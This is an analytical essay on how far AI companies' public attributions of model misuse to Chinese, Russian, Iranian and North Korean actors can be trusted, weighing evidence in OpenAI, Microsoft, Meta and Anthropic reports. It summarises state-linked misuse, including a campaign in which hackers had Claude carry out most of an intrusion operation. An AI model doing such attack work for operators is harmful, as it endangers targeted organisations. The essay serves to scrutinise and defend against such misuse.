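# How reliable is AI companies' attribution of model misuse to specific state actors?

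## What it means to attribute misuse to a state

Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an activity, based on evidence and held with some degree of confidence. Governments and security firms have long made such judgements about hacking. Companies that run large AI models now make them about their own users when they close accounts and announce that the people behind them had ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The public can seldom examine the evidence for these announcements.

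On 14 February 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that it had closed accounts associated with five "state-affiliated" hacking groups. Its post, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), gave a sentence or so to each group. A companion post, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), carried longer profiles. Together they give this picture:

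| Group | Tie to a state, as Microsoft described it | What the group did with the models |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | Chinese, "state-affiliated"; no government body named | Researched companies and security tools, debugged code, wrote scripts, produced text likely meant for phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into opening a file or giving up a password) |
| Salmon Typhoon | Chinese, "state-affiliated"; no government body named | Translated technical papers, looked up intelligence agencies, fixed coding errors, researched ways to hide processes on a computer |
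| Crimson Sandstorm | Iranian, "assessed to be connected" to the Revolutionary Guard | Wrote phishing emails, one of them meant to lure prominent feminists to a fake website; got help with app and web code; researched how malware avoids detection |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korean; no government body named | Identified think tanks and experts on North Korea, studied publicly known software flaws, drafted phishing text |
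| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence, "linked to GRU Unit 26165" | Researched satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, got help with scripts |

Most of this is ordinary office work, and OpenAI judged that its models gave limited help. It is newsworthy because of the middle column, for which the reader has the least evidence.

### Where the names came from

OpenAI was investigating groups that Microsoft already tracked. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* (2024), a bulletin published the same day, presents all five as actors that Microsoft tracks under those names. Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft used to call Strontium, overlaps with the group other researchers call APT28 or Fancy Bear. At the time, Microsoft was tracking more than 300 such actors, 160 of them working for nation-states, by correlating the online identities and servers they used. Its analysts collected records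 of activity from infrastructure they already associated with the groups and passed them to OpenAI, which could then look for misuse on its own platform.

The disclosure therefore combines two judgements with very different amounts of public evidence. The first is that a group such as Forest Blizzard belongs to Russian military intelligence. Several firms have studied the same or overlapping activity and published their findings. The second is that certain OpenAI accounts belonged to Forest Blizzard. For this, the companies published only a summary of what the users asked about, which fit the group's known interests, and none of the technical data behind the match. They did not give the number of accounts, any server or email addresses, the text of any prompt, or their level of confidence. OpenAI cited "collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft" and referred readers to Microsoft's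 post for technical details, but that post describes what the groups did without explaining how anyone matched them to accounts.

The match may well be sound. Traffic is strong evidence if only one hacking group uses the server it came from, but weak evidence if hundreds of strangers rent that server by the hour, and an outsider cannot tell which kind Microsoft had. Under the principles it announced that day, Microsoft shares data so that another provider can verify its findings independently. Neither company said whether OpenAI had verified the match.

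### Four claims in one headline

News outlets made the claim stronger within hours. OpenAI had written "state-affiliated", but the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers' use of AI models* (2024) used "state-backed", which implies that a government supports the work. "Affiliated" is vaguer, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft defined it. ITPro's *Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI* (2024) also described the use as "en masse", though the disclosure covered five groups.

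A statement that a state misused a model runs together four claims:

1. One operator runs these accounts. A set of accounts that a company judges to be under common control is an account cluster.
2. The operator is in country X. This is a claim of likely origin, the weakest that mentions a country at all.
3. The operator works for a state body or its contractor, which makes the activity state-linked.
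4. The state ordered the work, or at least backed it, which makes it state-sponsored.

An AI company can often establish from its own records that one person or group controls several accounts. The accounts may share a payment card, log in from the same IP address within minutes of each other, or submit the same unusual prompt. But a reseller who opens accounts in bulk for unrelated buyers would leave some of the same traces.

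Location is harder to establish, and it is not enough to attribute an operation to a state. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes a hypothetical operation carried out during Moscow business hours, from a Russian internet address, on a Cyrillic keyboard. It concludes that these clues are not enough to blame the Russian government, because any hacker in Russia could leave them, with or without official support, and so could a foreigner posing as one.

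Investigators often need to identify a person before they can trace an intrusion beyond a country to a specific state body. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe how Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, started with a hacker's nickname, "cpyy", and used registration data to connect it to Chen Ping. He then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder called "office" contained pictures of military hats and a building that Hartley located in Shanghai, at the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. Each step relied on information from outside the intrusion. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, though they report that other leading security firms are more sceptical of research into online personas.

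Companies usually cannot obtain proof that a government ordered an operation. In the Moonlight Maze case of the late 1990s, intruders stole data from the Pentagon, NASA and other American organizations. Investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources, and they checked old overhead imagery to see whether suspect buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan write that investigators could attribute the breaches to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after gathering this additional evidence.

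Contractors make the last step even harder. In *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, Pamment and Smith (2022) examined a database of 520 cases in which social media platforms removed accounts for covert manipulation. Public relations and marketing companies made up about 21 per cent of the actors that the platforms named, and governments made up 7 per cent. Many of those companies had probably acted for a client, but identifying the client requires financial records or private messages, because a platform's technical data cannot show who the client was.

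Other writers divide the problem differently but find the same gap. Herbert Lin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, distinguishes between the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. According to ORF America's *Whodunit in Cyberspace* (2023), the main uncertainty has shifted from the technical side to the link between the perpetrators and the government they work for. Rid and Buchanan's explanation is that forensic traces can establish how an intruder got in, but judgements about who is responsible, and why, rely increasingly on assumption.

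### What an AI company can see

A company that runs a model has an unusual kind of record, which includes users' prompts, the model's replies and any uploaded files. Like any online service, it also has users' email addresses, payment details, IP addresses and hours of activity. A firm that investigates a break-in infers the intruder's purpose from what was left behind, while an AI company may read that purpose in the user's own words before anything has happened. OpenAI says its investigators use its models to pursue leads and assess what adversaries intend.

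An AI company can directly observe only what happens on its own platform. OpenAI could see Charcoal Typhoon producing text, which it described as "likely for use in phishing campaigns". OpenAI was right to hedge, because it could not see whether anyone sent the email, who received it or whether it worked. The victim, the email provider or a security firm may know that, just as a social network can see what happens to a propaganda post after it is published there. Microsoft was an unusually good partner in this case because it sells operating systems, email and security software, and so sees attacks from the victims' side.

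An AI company cannot see a user's chain of command unless the user describes it. A prompt that mentions a ministry or a superior's instructions is useful evidence, but its anonymous author may be boasting, inventing a scenario to get round a refusal, or planting a false clue. Technical data can also mislead. A virtual private network, which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, hides the user's location, and a borrowed account shows someone else's billing details. An AI company is therefore well placed to establish that one operator controls several accounts, but less able to establish where that operator is. To link the operator to a government, it depends on information from others or on the operator's carelessness.

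### Evidence and confidence in threat intelligence

Threat intelligence analysts, who track hackers and propagandists, faced these limits long before chatbots. Pamment and Smith sort the evidence by kind. Technical evidence consists of digital traces such as internet addresses and domain registrations. Behavioural evidence is how an actor works, including its methods, posting patterns and hours. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political setting and who benefits. They also sort evidence by source. Anyone can examine open evidence, the company that owns a platform controls proprietary evidence, and governments hold classified evidence.

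Under that scheme, the February 2024 posts gave the public behavioural and contextual evidence (what the groups asked about and how well it matched their known interests), while the technical evidence that presumably carried the most weight stayed proprietary. Fit with known interests is a poor substitute, because many people who don't work for a military also look up radar imaging. Rid and Buchanan warn that relying on such fit can bias investigators. In their hypothetical example, Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists might assume that Iran had directed them, even if the evidence did not show it.

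The weight of each kind of evidence depends on the activity. For intrusions, analysts build their case on the technical traces left on the victim's machines. An influence operation, a covert and coordinated attempt to sway opinion, happens in public debate, where real people pick up and repeat the same messages. Analysts have to rely more on behaviour and context to attribute these operations, which leaves more room for interpretation.

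Analysts are supposed to say how sure they are. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) borrows its scale from US intelligence practice:

- High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the issue permits a solid judgement. The judgement can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but too thin or too weakly corroborated for more.
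- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that the sources themselves raise serious doubts.

The security firm Sophos has a stricter standard for high confidence. Under its *Confidence assessment*, the term also implies that analysts have few gaps in their information, have considered alternatives and have found little potential for deception. The US intelligence community has its own manual, *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018). ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, presents it on the *Cyber Threat Framework* web page as a set of best practices with a simple rubric for describing attribution "in the face of incomplete or contradictory information".

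Published reports often omit the confidence levels that the manuals call for. Of the 59 research reports on influence operations that Pamment and Smith reviewed, eight expressed high confidence in an attribution, two medium and none low. The rest either named nobody or named someone without giving a level, presenting the attribution as fact and sometimes admitting that they could not verify it. Microsoft's February 2024 post on hacking groups also gave no level. This broke no rule, because Microsoft wrote its scale for influence operations, but a level would have helped readers.

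The other norm is to publish indicators of compromise, technical traces of an intrusion that other defenders can search for. Rid and Buchanan divide these into three types, following Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin. Atomic indicators are single facts, such as an internet address or a domain name. Computed indicators include the hash of a file, a short fingerprint that stays the same as long as the file does. Behavioural indicators are combinations of actions, such as a certain style of phishing email to junior staff followed by unauthorised remote connections to other machines. An organisation that finds a published indicator in its own logs learns that it may be a victim, and its finding gives the original claim some outside support. Anthropic published no indicators when it attributed an espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group in November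 2025. Some misuse leaves little to publish, since asking a model about satellite protocols, for example, leaves no trace on anyone else's network.

Attackers can fake all these traces. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016), a survey of deception by hackers, stresses that every step of attribution is inexact and depends heavily on interpretation. Working hours and language are the easiest to forge. The Russian firm Kaspersky found Spanish slang in the code of a piece of spyware called Careto, and Spanish settings on the developers' machines. Rid and Buchanan consider such clues worth having, but say that a sophisticated operator could fake them fairly easily. The forger may not need to fool the experts. The Cipher Brief suggests that the aim of a false flag can be to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will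 to respond.

It is uncertain how often states disguise their operations as another country's. Kevin Mandia, then head of the security firm Mandiant, argued in SC Magazine's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* that modern nations hold back because they do not want everyone else doing it. That is a reason to think elaborate forgeries are uncommon. It applies less to AI accounts, where a user may need only a rented server and a different language to pass as someone from another country.

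### The case for withholding evidence, and its cost

Companies have good reasons to withhold their evidence. Prompts are private, and if a company has misjudged an account, publishing them would expose an innocent customer. Logs may contain stolen documents or the names of victims who don't yet know they were hacked. Operators who learn which mistake exposed them will not repeat it. Publicity does change their behaviour. Kaspersky told Rid and Buchanan that the people behind Careto dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. After Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in 2013, the activity Mandiant had described stopped for 41 days. Defenders may welcome such a pause, but investigators lose sight of a group they had been watching.

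Pamment and Smith accept much of this, with some suspicion. They think platforms exaggerate the limits set by privacy law when it suits them, and that withholding information also protects the business. Of the 59 reports they examined, 26 cited someone else's attribution and another ten added their own evidence to one. Outside researchers often received a tip from the platform, studied the public posts and published alongside the takedown, without seeing the technical data. Several reports can therefore appear to support an attribution independently when they all rely on one company's judgement.

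Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting the company's mistakes. Rid and Buchanan point to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Several firms and institutes publicly analyzed different parts of it. In their view, publication begins a new stage of attribution, because other people bring new evidence, and it lets defenders elsewhere block the same servers and files.

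Companies can publish more than a name without publishing a user's logs. Pamment and Smith think it unrealistic to expect companies to release their most sensitive data, and ask instead for the method, the criteria and the level of confidence. In February 2024, a few sentences would have met that request by stating what kind of evidence tied the accounts to each group, whether OpenAI had checked that evidence independently, and how sure the two companies were.

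## How to judge the evidence a company publishes

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gave the public much more to examine than the company had provided two years earlier. It contains seven case studies of scams and covert operations, with screenshots, translated excerpts and pictures of public posts. OpenAI's investigators read the accounts' records, then searched the open internet for posts that matched what the users had written or described. The resulting evidence varies a lot in strength. A reader can judge it by taking each clue separately, asking what else could have produced it, and deciding whether it is evidence about the user's location, employer or orders.

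### Clues to a location

"Silver Lining Playbook" is OpenAI's name for a small set of accounts that it judged likely to come from China. The users asked ChatGPT to draft English emails from employees of Nimbus Hub Consulting, supposedly a Hong Kong firm, inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. They also asked where US federal offices were, and one wanted simple instructions for installing face-swapping software. OpenAI published these clues:

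| Clue | What else could explain it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in Simplified Chinese, though Hong Kong normally uses Traditional characters | A mainlander working in Hong Kong, or a user from Singapore or Malaysia, where Simplified characters are also standard | The user probably learned to write on the mainland |
| Activity mostly during mainland business hours | Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and Perth keep the same time as Beijing | The user works office hours somewhere in that time zone |
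| Use of a VPN | OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, so ordinary users there need one too | Very little |
| Emails that flatter the target, offer vague but well-paid work and move quickly to WhatsApp or Zoom | Fraud, or a private firm collecting business information | The user probably meant to deceive |

The working hours fit both Hong Kong and the mainland, so only the choice of characters can distinguish them. That choice is a fairly good clue here because the users wrote their prompts in private. In public, people may disguise where they are from. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described in March 2026 a Chinese network that wrote in Traditional characters and used Taiwanese internet addresses to pass as Taiwanese. Users have less reason to keep up a disguise when giving instructions to a chatbot, so "likely" is a fair word for the origin.

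The evidence for a state employer is much weaker. OpenAI compared the emails to the way foreign intelligence services recruit and pointed to government warnings about fake consulting firms. It claimed only a "possible intention for adversarial recruitment", named no agency, and said it could not determine whether anyone had sent the emails.

Even a correct location may suggest the wrong sponsor. In "Trolling Stone", another of the February cases, the users defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. OpenAI traced the activity to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and probably Argentina and Kazakhstan, and linked the Pakistani part to an actor for hire. Most of the other users wrote in Russian. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) called them "Russian-based actors", a location OpenAI had not given.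 OpenAI's own headlines can also be imprecise. The title of its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, suggests a tie to the state, but the text describes accounts "likely originating from China".

### One account and the Chinese police

The February case that drew the most attention involved a single ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". The user mostly used ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. In mid-October 2025 the user also asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of October the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

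OpenAI does not explain how it connected this person to the police. It may have relied on the status reports, which discuss public security officers and teams in the user's province, on account details, or on an outside tip. These sources would deserve very different weights. "Associated with" could also describe a police officer, a civilian clerk or a contractor's employee. News stories were more specific. CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* refers to "a Chinese law enforcement official" and then to "the agency". Lyngaas's CNN story, *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, also calls the user an official.

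OpenAI did publish matches between the user's descriptions and publicly available online material. The most telling match is a hashtag that means "right-wing symbiont", one of several that the operation had launched, according to the user's status report. OpenAI found it in small quantities on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October. The posts carried memes that accused Takaichi of far-right ties and complained about American tariffs, both themes in the plan that ChatGPT had refused to refine. In November a more idiomatic version of the phrase appeared with the same memes, and one YouTube channel used both versions.

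OpenAI gives no exact date for the status report, so the user could have seen the hashtag online and taken credit for it. But that would not explain the plan, which the user typed before the earliest posts that OpenAI describes. Many people accused Takaichi of far-right sympathies, so an overlap in themes proves little by itself. But the same themes combined with such an odd phrase are hard to explain as coincidence, and the user probably knew about the campaign from the inside.

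The dates of the accounts are weaker evidence. The YouTube channel dates from 27 October, and one Pixiv account made all its posts that day. But Takaichi had just become prime minister, which would have attracted new critics anyway.

In one prompt, the user also described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That exact phrase is the logo of revealscum[.]com, which OpenAI had linked in May 2024 to Spamouflage, a Chinese network of fake accounts that researchers have followed since 2019. The site was public, so knowing its name does not prove that the user helped to run it. OpenAI also found an X account that posted the Takaichi hashtag in November 2025. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January insulting the dissident Li Ying, known as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders.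 The user had described attacks on both.

As far as OpenAI could tell, its models had not generated any of this public material. Its investigators were therefore matching posts to a user's description of them, which is weaker evidence than matching posts to ChatGPT's own output. They had the stronger evidence in "Fish Food", a case about accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, where they found ChatGPT's comments posted word for word on X and Telegram. That shows where the text came from, although OpenAI could not confirm how it reached the accounts that posted it.

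The matches in the Chinese case make it likely that the user had inside knowledge of a real operation. They do not show who employed the user, because a contractor would have known the same hashtag. The reader has to trust earlier attributions of Spamouflage and evidence that OpenAI has not published to accept the link to the police.

### How far to believe an operator's own reports

OpenAI's summary describes an effort with "at least hundreds of staff" and thousands of fake accounts. These figures come from the ChatGPT user. One draft report claimed that 300 operators worked on influence operations in the user's province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI's own search found only a few instances of the hashtags, and CyberScoop pointed out that there was evidence of only one ChatGPT account.

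People who write status reports for a superior have a reason to inflate them. Meta's *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) gives this warning when discussing the Russian firms behind Doppelganger, a campaign that imitated Western news sites. It says that such firms are "incentivized to exaggerate their own effectiveness" and that analysts should not measure impact by the operators' claims. Ben Nimmo, the report's first-listed author, is now principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence team. In the remarks that Axios quotes, he told reporters without qualification that the Chinese operations were "large scale, resource intensive and sustained".

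The user's figures are still worth taking seriously, partly because some are unflattering. The user recorded that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms drew more than 300 shares or comments, and that platforms had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. Someone inventing a success would probably have left these out. Meta's removal of 7,704 Facebook accounts in its 2023 action against Spamouflage also shows that Chinese networks can reach this size. Hundreds of staff is therefore plausible, but it remains one user's claim. OpenAI concedes that it "cannot prove or disprove all the user's claims". In the same publication, it says more bluntly that its primary source on a Cambodian romance scam was the scammers' own inputs, and that it could not verify them.

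Operators' internal paperwork has turned up repeatedly. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that in June 2025 OpenAI found that the people behind a Chinese operation called "Sneer Review" had used its tools to write a performance review of their own work. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), published in October, reports that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to update their bosses, which helped OpenAI attribute campaigns that nobody had previously tied to Russia. Such paperwork is most useful when investigators can compare it with behaviour. OpenAI said the "Sneer Review" network's social media activity closely mirrored the procedures in the review. Investigators can't check a headcount in the same way, because it leaves no comparable public trace.

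### What a social media platform can add

Unlike an AI company, a social media platform can see fake accounts log in, buy advertisements, share one another's posts and sometimes attract real readers. Meta's 2023 attribution of Spamouflage shows how much more evidence a platform can publish as a result.

Nimmo and colleagues described clusters of accounts run in shifts from different parts of China. Posts came in bursts in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, Beijing time, with breaks for lunch and supper. Clusters hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers. Hundreds of accounts posted the same supposedly personal comment, occasionally with a serial number still attached, as if someone had copied it from a list. The operators paid for their advertisements mostly in Chinese yuan, Hong Kong dollars and US dollars. Any of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but it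 is hard to think of one that explains them all.

Meta also published indicators, including headlines with distinctive errors such as "Rummors and truth of COVID-19", so outside researchers could check whether it had grouped the accounts correctly.

Meta disclosed no more than OpenAI about the police connection. It wrote that it had "found links to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement" but did not describe the links. Fortune (2023) noted that Meta named no specific agency or organisation. The public evidence is therefore strong for common control and location, but there is almost none for who employed the operators. OpenAI's 2026 case has the same gap because it cites Meta's attribution as part of the background.

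The same analyst, Nimmo, also worked on both attributions. He co-wrote the 2019 report by the research firm Graphika that gave Spamouflage its name, then was listed first on Meta's report before he moved to OpenAI. His experience is a reason to take the work seriously, but he could have carried a mistaken assumption from one organisation to the next. Google, the security firm Mandiant and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) have also reported on parts of the network, so the evidence that it exists does not come only from him.

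Meta and OpenAI worked from different records when they investigated "No Bell", a Russian operation aimed at Africa. Meta removed 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages, which posed as local news sources and had spent about $7,000 on advertisements. It passed its findings to OpenAI, which then found a ChatGPT account used to write material for some of the Pages. The user mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian, saying they came from a manager. Facebook publicly listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine for some of the Pages. OpenAI also matched the account to articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. The photograph used for Godsin had appeared years earlier on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

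Meta calls OpenAI's investigation independent. OpenAI used separate records, but it knew from Meta's tip where to look and what to expect. The two sets of evidence make a strong case that the Pages and the ChatGPT account belonged to one operation with a Russian connection. In their accounts of the case, neither company attributed the operation to a particular Russian government body.

Meta still publishes these reports, but twice a year instead of quarterly. The first for 2026 came out on 11 March, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the second, the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), came out in August. Meta also still posts indicators on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some of its recent attributions are more specific than OpenAI's. In March it attributed a network "with high confidence" to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator with a history of government-related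 contracts. In August it attributed two campaigns to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government, and named operational overlaps with Doppelganger, including a shared contractor. For other campaigns it still reports only "links to individuals in Russia".

### Authorship and impact

Proof that a state-linked group wrote a post is not evidence that the post influenced anyone. OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined Meta. The scale has six categories:

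1. The operation stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond one community on each.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent figures amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

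Authorship and impact need separate evidence, as one batch of posts from "Fish Food" shows, a case OpenAI put at the top of Category 3. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Views ranged from 57, for an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for an account with more than 600,000. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. The figures fit that explanation, but follower count does not account for the whole difference, because the larger account received about one view for every four followers and the smaller one about one for every fifteen. Six tweets are also a small sample, and a view does not show that a reader believed the tweet.

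The scale measures how an operation spreads, so a large audience doesn't guarantee a high rating. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, yet "Fish Food" ranks below "No Bell" and "Trolling Stone", whose social media posts attracted little attention. OpenAI placed the latter two at the low end of Category 4 because news sites had published some of their articles. If the operators paid for publication, that rating reflects their budget more than their ability to convince editors. Meta noted that the placements in "No Bell" were consistent with outside reports of Russian entities paying African outlets. Forbidden Stories, a journalism consortium, analysed leaked documents from a Russian influence network that listed payments for articles on several continents. Nothing published ties that network to the "No Bell" account, however. Graphika's *Umbrae Ex Machina* traces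 Russia's use of invented reporters and experts in African media back to at least 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

OpenAI gave "cyber special operations" no impact rating. The anti-Takaichi posts it found would have scored poorly, with single-digit views on YouTube and at most 108 for a meme on Pixiv. OpenAI's policy staff argued in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter released with the findings, that anyone who measures Chinese operations "by likes and retweets" is missing the point. They are partly right, because a forged obituary or a threat to a dissident's family can do harm without being shared. But the evidence that these operations succeeded comes largely from the user's own reports, so dropping the public measure of impact makes readers rely more on the least reliable source.

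Outside researchers have mostly studied the wider campaigns against Takaichi. They cannot test OpenAI's claim about the user's employer without the account's records. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Lyngaas that the findings clearly demonstrated China's use of AI, but he was interpreting OpenAI's evidence, not adding his own.

Researchers who collected their own data have found similar activity but disagree about its effect. The Asia Business Daily reports that Nikkei identified about 400 China-linked accounts that attacked Takaichi around Japan's February 2026 election, and judged their impact on the result limited. The newspaper's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election* reports that the firm Japan Nexus Intelligence counted about 3,000 coordinated accounts. Khabarhub (2026) reports that analysts of another network, which resembled Spamouflage,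 also found little engagement but thought the accounts were trying to game recommendation algorithms, which could show a post to thousands of people who never respond to it. In The Strategist's *Normalising disinformation*, ASPI and Japan Nexus Intelligence argue that takedowns and publicity have weakened the covert networks over the longer term, and that Beijing now relies more on state media and diplomats who speak under their own names.

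## How to check a claim when the company withholds its evidence

After OpenAI described the campaign against Takaichi, anyone could search X and Pixiv for the posts. Claims about hacking are harder to check because the traces are on the victims' networks. Outsiders see them only if a victim, a security firm or the AI company publishes them. In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a hacking campaign but published no traces.

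### The GTG-1002 report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Human operators picked roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They had built software that passed most of the work to Claude, and they stepped in mainly to approve important decisions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over ten days, the company closed the accounts, notified affected organisations and brought in the authorities.

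Anthropic called the group it labelled GTG-1002 "Chinese state-sponsored" without explaining how it reached that conclusion. The 13-page report names no victim, server, malware file or Chinese agency. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" in the attribution, but the full report gives no confidence level.

Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and said it relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools of the kind security testers use. Investigators often link an intrusion to a known group by comparing custom malware, and these operators left little of it.

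### The grounds Anthropic gave later

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons for the attribution in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. One was that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers. This may be his best evidence, especially if the overlap included a server that nobody else used. But the article does not say what overlapped, or with whom. It calls the group "previously unknown", so the overlap may not have been enough to match it to a particular group. Similar behaviour would count for less than a shared server, because hackers copy one another and this group used common tools.

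Klein also said that the targets closely matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The published categories of target are too broad to test this, because criminals and other countries' spies also break into technology companies, banks and government agencies. The targets' names could be far more persuasive, for instance if the targets had nothing in common except Beijing's interest in them.

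His other clues concern timing. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to be inactive on one Chinese holiday. CyberScoop rightly calls these details circumstantial. Office hours suggest salaried staff, who could work for a ministry, a contractor or a private firm. The holiday is hard to identify from the published dates, because mainland China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025, and Anthropic's ten-day investigation began in mid-September. The inactive day may have come earlier in the campaign, since Anthropic did not say when the campaign started. One day is weak evidence in any case. Chinese offices open on certain weekends to make up for long holidays, and it would be much stronger evidence if the group had followed that calendar.

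Klein said he could not divulge all the evidence, but that Anthropic had given indicators of compromise to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Anthropic therefore had indicators and chose not to make them public. The recipients can protect themselves and may spot a mistake, but the public learns nothing unless a recipient reports what it found. The evidence Klein disclosed makes a Chinese origin plausible, but the claim of state sponsorship depends almost entirely on an overlap he did not describe and evidence he withheld.

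### What the critics disputed

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators and described only off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. A security specialist who goes by djnn said such a report normally includes domain names, file hashes, the dates and origins of phishing emails, and the tools the hackers used. In a post quoted by The Stack, djnn wrote that little of the information could be verified without these details.

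Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign and wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often humans had to intervene. Her questions are about uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it, so the answers would not identify the hackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of seeking favourable regulation, and settling that charge would not identify them either.

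These critics showed that outsiders could not verify the attribution. That does not show the attribution was wrong, and none of them produced evidence of a different culprit.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, came closer to challenging the attribution itself, though her objection was more to the usual account of the motive. She told CyberScoop it was odd that Chinese state hackers would use a major American model when they had private ones, since the American company was likely to catch them. She suggested they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington, which would still leave Beijing as the sponsor. But OpenAI has also caught Chinese-language hackers using ChatGPT for routine work, so the choice of Claude is not so strange, and the hackers may simply have wanted a good tool.

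### Letters, testimony and news reports

Only a source with its own evidence can corroborate a claim. The letters members of Congress sent after the disclosure do not qualify. On 26 November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify. The committee repeated in its letter that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but cited only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal story in the footnotes.

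On 2 December 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst wrote to the National Cyber Director, quoting Anthropic's "high confidence" and requesting answers by 9 January 2026 (Senator Hassan's office, 2025). They asked which agencies had joined the investigation and whether the group had targeted US agencies or contractors. Their questions add no evidence for the attribution, but an agency with its own intelligence could have corroborated it by answering.

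Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for advanced risks from AI, testified under oath on 17 December. In the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he describes the group as "sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party". He also said that the hackers had invested significant resources and used sophisticated network infrastructure to avoid detection. If so, Saade's suggestion that they wanted to be caught is less likely. But without more detail from Anthropic, neither the resources nor the infrastructure points to a particular country. An oath gives a witness good reason to be careful, but Graham was still speaking for the company that had made the claim. He also changed the sponsor from the Chinese state to the party that controls it. Anthropic's report had not named the party, and Klein had compared the targets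 with the goals of a ministry.

Others changed the claim again as they repeated it. Lee wrote in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* of about "30 US targets", although Anthropic had described targets in several countries. CyberScoop, in its story about the House letter, more cautiously called the campaign "likely-Chinese". These are not separate confirmations, because they all repeat Anthropic's claim.

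Neither congressional letter cites a government agency or security firm that had reached the same conclusion from its own evidence. Nor does Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". This may not be a retraction, because Anthropic gave no reason for the change in wording and used "suspected" for other state-sponsored groups in the same report. But the new wording better describes what the public evidence supports.

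### A Russian case with published indicators

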